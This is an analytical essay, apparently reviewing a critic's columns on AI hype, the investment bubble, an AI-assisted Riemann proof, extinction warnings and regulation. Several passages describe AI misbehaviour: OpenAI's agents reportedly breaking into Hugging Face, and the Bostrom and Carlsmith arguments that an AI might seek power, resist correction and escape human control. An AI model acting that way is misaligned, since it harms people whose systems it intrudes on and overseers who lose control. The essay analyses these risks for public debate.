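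Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks on the list. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do them all. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced a higher stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk had not replied a week after the first offer. The list is still valuable as a dated forecast because, as Astral Codex Ten complained at the time, people redefine AGI whenever they argue about it.

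By late 2026 the forecast looked doubtful. Leading models can read a whole novel and discuss its characters' motives, and they can do something similar with film, though by a strict standard they may not be reliable. In March 2026, according to The Spectator (2026), the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its AI had translated a celebrated proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is the fifth task, but done for one proof rather than for arbitrary ones. AI also writes programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but few programmers would guarantee that they are free of bugs.

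The cooking task supports Marcus most clearly. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a biotechnology company, told Transformer that engineers cannot reproduce anything like the human hand, and a robot that struggles at a laboratory bench is unlikely to be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen. Marcus had ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise, but machines have not progressed in that order and are much closer to formalizing proofs than to making dinner.

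On a generous reading, AI has already managed or nearly managed three of the five, with three years to go, but Marcus could still win on a strict reading. He has since agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Under their published terms, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide.

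Ball and Marcus also reject the idea that making networks bigger will be enough. Ball calls it "absurdly naive" to suppose that AI works like the human mind and will therefore match it "simply by scaling it up". In February 2025 Marcus wrote in Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. They may both be right about pure scaling, but developers have not relied on it. They have also built agents and trained models on problems with checkable answers. Even if pure scaling fails, readers can infer little from that about how fast the field will progress by other methods. A machine also does not have to work like a human mind to do the same tasks.

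### The bubble

In his column *AI is a bubble that is going to burst*, Ball argues that AI and technology companies have pushed up share prices partly by investing in one another. If a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on chips, both look healthier, but trouble at one can quickly spread to the other. He also cites a warning from the Bank of England and a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to which 95 per cent of businesses that had adopted AI had seen no return.

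The Bank of England's warning was milder than Ball's summary of it. In October 2025 its Financial Policy Committee said that share prices looked stretched, especially those of AI-focused technology companies, and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. Ball wrote that, according to the Bank, the growth in AI stocks had become "unsustainable", which is closer to a forecast than to a statement of risk.

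The MIT figure is weaker evidence. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit.

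About 60 per cent of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a specific business task, 20 per cent had tried one and 5 per cent had succeeded with one. The 95 per cent includes organizations that never tried one, and about one in four of those that did try succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did better, at around 40 per cent. The report recommended AI agents that learn from use, and Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents. Ball often asks what forecasters have to sell, and he could have asked the same about this report.

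A year later the bubble had not burst, and customers were paying AI companies far more. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Businesses do not usually multiply their spending on something that does nothing for them, so Ball's remark about "feeble" returns now looks mistaken.

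Ball's worry about the sums at stake is still reasonable. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its growth slows sharply, those commitments could bankrupt it and hurt its suppliers. Investors can also overpay for a technology that works, as they did for railways. But Ball gave no date for the crash, so he can keep predicting it indefinitely.

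### A milestone in mathematics

The pattern of the prime numbers depends on where a certain function equals zero, and the Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Ball reports that the proof takes up 250,000 pages and 17 million lines of computer code, far more than anyone could read. The proof-checking program Lean has checked it, and according to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*, Lean requires every definition and inference to be explicit.

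Ball had never said that AI could not prove hard theorems, so the essay does not strictly contradict him. But the milestone came from an LLM, the kind of AI he had thought more overrated. In the bubble column, he wrote that much of AI's help to science came from "old-fashioned 'machine learning'", while LLMs had driven the frenzy and were "churning out literally mindless slop".

Ball remains as critical of the industry's beliefs as before. The magazine's summary of the essay refers to a "fever dream of techno-utopianism and chiliastic rapture" borrowed from science fiction (chiliasm is the belief in a coming thousand-year paradise). Its introduction says that producing proofs is only part of mathematics, and interpreting them and explaining their significance is "a human endeavor".

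This is a reasonable description of 2026, and people inside the industry say similar things. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said after an earlier run of results that AI had not "solved math" and was not building new branches of it. But the number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in Physics World, credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas", and it is hard to see why a machine that can produce such ideas could never explain a proof. An essay in Boston Review shows that philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is. A practical test would be whether an AI can turn the 250,000 pages into an argument that a mathematician can follow, or pose a conjecture that mathematicians think is worth years of work.

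Critics of hype can underestimate AI. AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and few mathematicians had expected them to get so good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Before the November proof, Scientific American ran an article headlined *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The article was accurate and useful to anyone who had heard otherwise, but a reader who took it as a guide to what Claude would do next would have been badly wrong.

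None of this makes the promise about disease credible. A computer can check a proof as soon as someone has written it in Lean, and a model can learn from thousands of failed attempts in a day. But a trial that measures five-year survival in cancer patients has to follow them for five years, whether a person or an AI designed the drug.

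## Extinction warnings and who sets the terms of debate

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at almost everything. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

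Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that he considered the risk from current models low, but the 10 per cent figure made the headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says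 more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that within days dozens of members of Congress were calling for action, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told Parliament that AI posed "risks to national security".

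Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but he objects to how the media handled it. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might wipe people out, he pointed to how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had.

### Who counts as an expert

Ball complains that interviewers assumed the people who make the technology must know best. In *Prospect* he quotes the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Someone who can train a language model has no special knowledge of how governments, armies or markets will respond to it. The line beneath the headline of Ball's September column makes a stronger claim, that people in the industry are less reliable commentators because they work there.

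That is too strong. Hubinger may have no special insight into the odds of extinction, but he is very well placed to say whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, since his own team would have to come up with it. A good interviewer would have dropped the question of odds and asked him about the plan.

Many of the people who warn about extinction also have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an open letter that Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and about 400 scientists signed in October. The signatories ask for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record when containment fails. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip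 maker Nvidia, called the predictions "hurtful" and wants them to stop. Huang has a stake in AI, as Coxon's former colleagues do, so anyone who considers them unreliable for that reason should consider him unreliable too.

Ball also distrusts Hinton because of his claims about AI and consciousness, which, Ball writes, leave cognitive scientists "with their heads in their hands". VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, also rejects the idea that today's language models are conscious, but argues that consciousness hardly matters to whether AI is an existential risk. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If you analysed a program and found that running it would destroy the human race, learning that it would also be conscious would not change your prediction. Hinton could therefore be right about the danger even if he is wrong about consciousness.

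Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists is a better reason for doubt, though mainly about his sense of timing. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his argument that an AI pursuing the goal people gave it may derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of humans. Anyone can evaluate that argument without knowing who made it.

### Where a figure like 10 per cent comes from

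Ball says Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". Some probabilities come from counting, as when an insurer uses records of past fires to estimate that one house in a thousand will burn down. Nobody has records of extinctions by AI, so Hubinger's figure can only be a subjective probability, a measure of his degree of belief.

Philosophers usually use bets to make such beliefs precise. A person who gives an event a 10 per cent chance should be willing to pay up to 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens. The main rule is consistency. Someone who gave extinction 10 per cent and survival 95 per cent would pay £1.05 for a ticket on each, and would lose 5p whatever happened, since only one ticket would pay out. But consistency is a weak test, because a person who gives extinction a 0.1 per cent chance can pass it as easily as one who gives it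 10 or 90.

A track record would justify more confidence. If a weather forecaster gives many days a 10 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about one in ten of them. No one can build up a record like that for extinction. A forecaster can, however, split the event into steps and defend a number for each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which looked ahead to 2070. Each of his estimates assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

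- building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable: 65 per cent
- people have strong incentives to build and use it: 80 per cent
- making such AI safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use: 40 per cent
- some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65 per cent
- humanity permanently loses control: 40 per cent
- the loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent

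These multiply to about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Since an estimate like this can be published with its derivation, Ball was right to ask for Hubinger's. The derivation also shows how uncertain the result is. Changing either 40 per cent figure to 80 doubles it, and experts disagree about even the first step. One respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the biggest risk was that people rule out catastrophe as impossible. Another answered that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!"

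Hinton has in effect conceded most of Ball's point. In 2025, according to Fortune, he called his own figure of 10 to 20 per cent a "wild guess". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes him telling the BBC, after endorsing Hubinger's estimate, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Hinton answers that a rough number is enough. If you heard that a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, he told the *Guardian*, you would not get on. His comparison is about how sure anyone needs to be before acting, although bus crashes, unlike extinctions, can be counted to estimate the risk. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, expresses in its title the principle that the greater the possible harm, the smaller the probability that deserves attention. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing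 eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

A warning of disaster needs some evidence for its estimated probability, or anyone could command the world's attention by inventing a large enough disaster. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure how safe advanced AI is. Sceptics need evidence too. The headline "We're all going to die, but not from AI", whoever wrote it, is a forecast of roughly zero, also given without any derivation.

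### An old story or a new argument

Ball objects to how extinction warnings frame the debate more than to their estimates of the risk. People who argue about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 have already accepted that intelligent machines are coming. In his October essay, he argues that the industry set these terms by drawing on old stories about such machines. He says it presents technical progress as practically a law of nature and has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us cannot comprehend, which makes the danger seem like further proof of their genius.

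The old stories clearly have some influence. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that warnings like Coxon's tap into "our very primal fears". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that science fiction distracted people from what AI could currently do. One said that the vivid scenarios in books about superintelligence are easy to talk about but may not be the greatest risk.

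Nine days before Ball's essay, the same magazine published Mudd's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, which takes nearly the opposite view. Mudd argues that people can barely imagine an AI catastrophe because they hear about it as abstract talk of probabilities and alignment failures, while the people accelerating AI imagine their utopia in rich detail, with diseases cured and humanity escaping Earth. Familiar stories can also make a warning easier to dismiss. Hinton says that a few years ago people thought rogue agents that talk to one another were science fiction.

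Ball's own examples make it hard to believe that the industry invented the fear of human extinction from AI, though AI executives have certainly spread it. He mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. He also mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to stop the AI companies.

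These books also contain an argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarize the reasoning found in Bostrom and others:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged.
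3. An AI that can improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist, for the reasons in step 2.
5. By then it will be too capable for them to regain control.

The argument doesn't depend on malice or feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares think its conclusion is very likely, though not certain. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the book's title to a shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. Ball introduces their view as "terrified (and some say terrifying)", which describes its mood. The argument's five steps would be just as strong if the person making it were terrified, had the industry's full support and reminded everyone of *Frankenstein*.

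To defeat the argument, a critic has to reject one of its steps. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball often cites, as saying in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Bostrom answers that intelligence is skill at achieving goals, and a system could combine great skill with almost any goal. Recent events give his view a little support, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though current models can discuss human values fluently. The third step looks easier to reject, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will lead to explosive progress or run into diminishing returns.

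Ball's argument is stronger when he attacks the idea that progress is inevitable. The researchers Coxon described keep going because they expect a competitor to overtake them. That is a prediction about companies and governments, and here they really have no special authority. The *New York Times* editorial that Mudd discusses makes a similar point by recalling that countries managed to restrain nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares also think governments could stop the race, so on this question Ball has more in common with the most extreme doomers than with many people in the industry.

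### The smokescreen

Ball credits Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, with the smokescreen argument that talk of existential threats may, "whether intentionally or not", hide the real dangers. The dangers Ball lists are fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, violation of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He adds that alarm might even help sell AI, since a technology that could end civilization must be very powerful.

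Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the accusation much more forcefully. Kayser-Bril argues that, whereas tobacco companies fought regulation by saying the evidence of harm was too weak, AI companies talk about enormous future harms, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. Kayser-Bril points out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules at almost the same time and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

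Kayser-Bril thinks alarm helps companies escape regulation, but Ough describes the opposite suspicion, that it brings regulation only rich companies can afford to obey. The researcher Parker Thayer called Coxon's posts the start of a public relations operation to get AI regulated "into oblivion", and noted that some of the people who spread them shared funders with Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, agreed. Critics can evidently find a commercial motive for the warnings whether they expect them to lead to more regulation or less.

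The salesmanship theory has some support. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot say that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to warn them. The warnings did not frighten them off. But the company's soaring revenue is enough to explain their interest, and Huang would have little reason to complain about alarm if it were good for sales. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and think ChatGPT probably caused both. Ball would want readers to know that one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

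The claim that extinction warnings make people care less about present harms is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

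The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the same headlines' effect on opinions about present harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

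| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result favours the smokescreen argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants consistently rated present harms as more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

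This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can give every danger a ten, while a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

### What governments have done

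In Britain, laws about catastrophe have not crowded out laws about the harms on Ball's list, which suggests that the smokescreen has not worked on the government there. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that in 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud. That month the government also introduced a bill to ban AI tools made for generating child abuse images. In June 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

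Artists fared badly on copyright. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies reveal which works they had trained on, but the government refused and promised reports instead. It had earlier proposed letting companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Extinction warnings had almost nothing to do with this. Ministers wanted AI investment and economic growth, so the hype that Ball accuses Starmer's government of believing is a better explanation. Kayser-Bril's example is similar. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after von der Leyen's speech, and when the Commission proposed delaying parts of it in November 2025, it mainly cited the burden on business. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that as companies warn of existential risk, the public should demand more from them than promises of growth.

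Burnham's record gives the smokescreen argument more support. In a speech on 30 November 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he proposed an international "Manchester Compact". But according to Business Quarter, he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. That order lets a prime minister sound serious about the end of human control while artists and fraud victims wait for legislation.

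American lawmakers mostly dealt with present harms first. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without consent. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against sexual and election deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Courts later struck down two of the election laws. Congress passed a law against publishing sexual deepfakes in 2025 but left copyright to the courts. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

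State laws on the most advanced models came later. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027. They require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, so Kayser-Bril's worry about voluntary rules still applies. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers, so large companies could not easily use it against start-ups.

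These laws also require companies to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Legislators wrote the laws with catastrophe in mind, but the reports could also reveal the ordinary security failures that Ball and Mitchell blamed for the break-in at Hugging Face.
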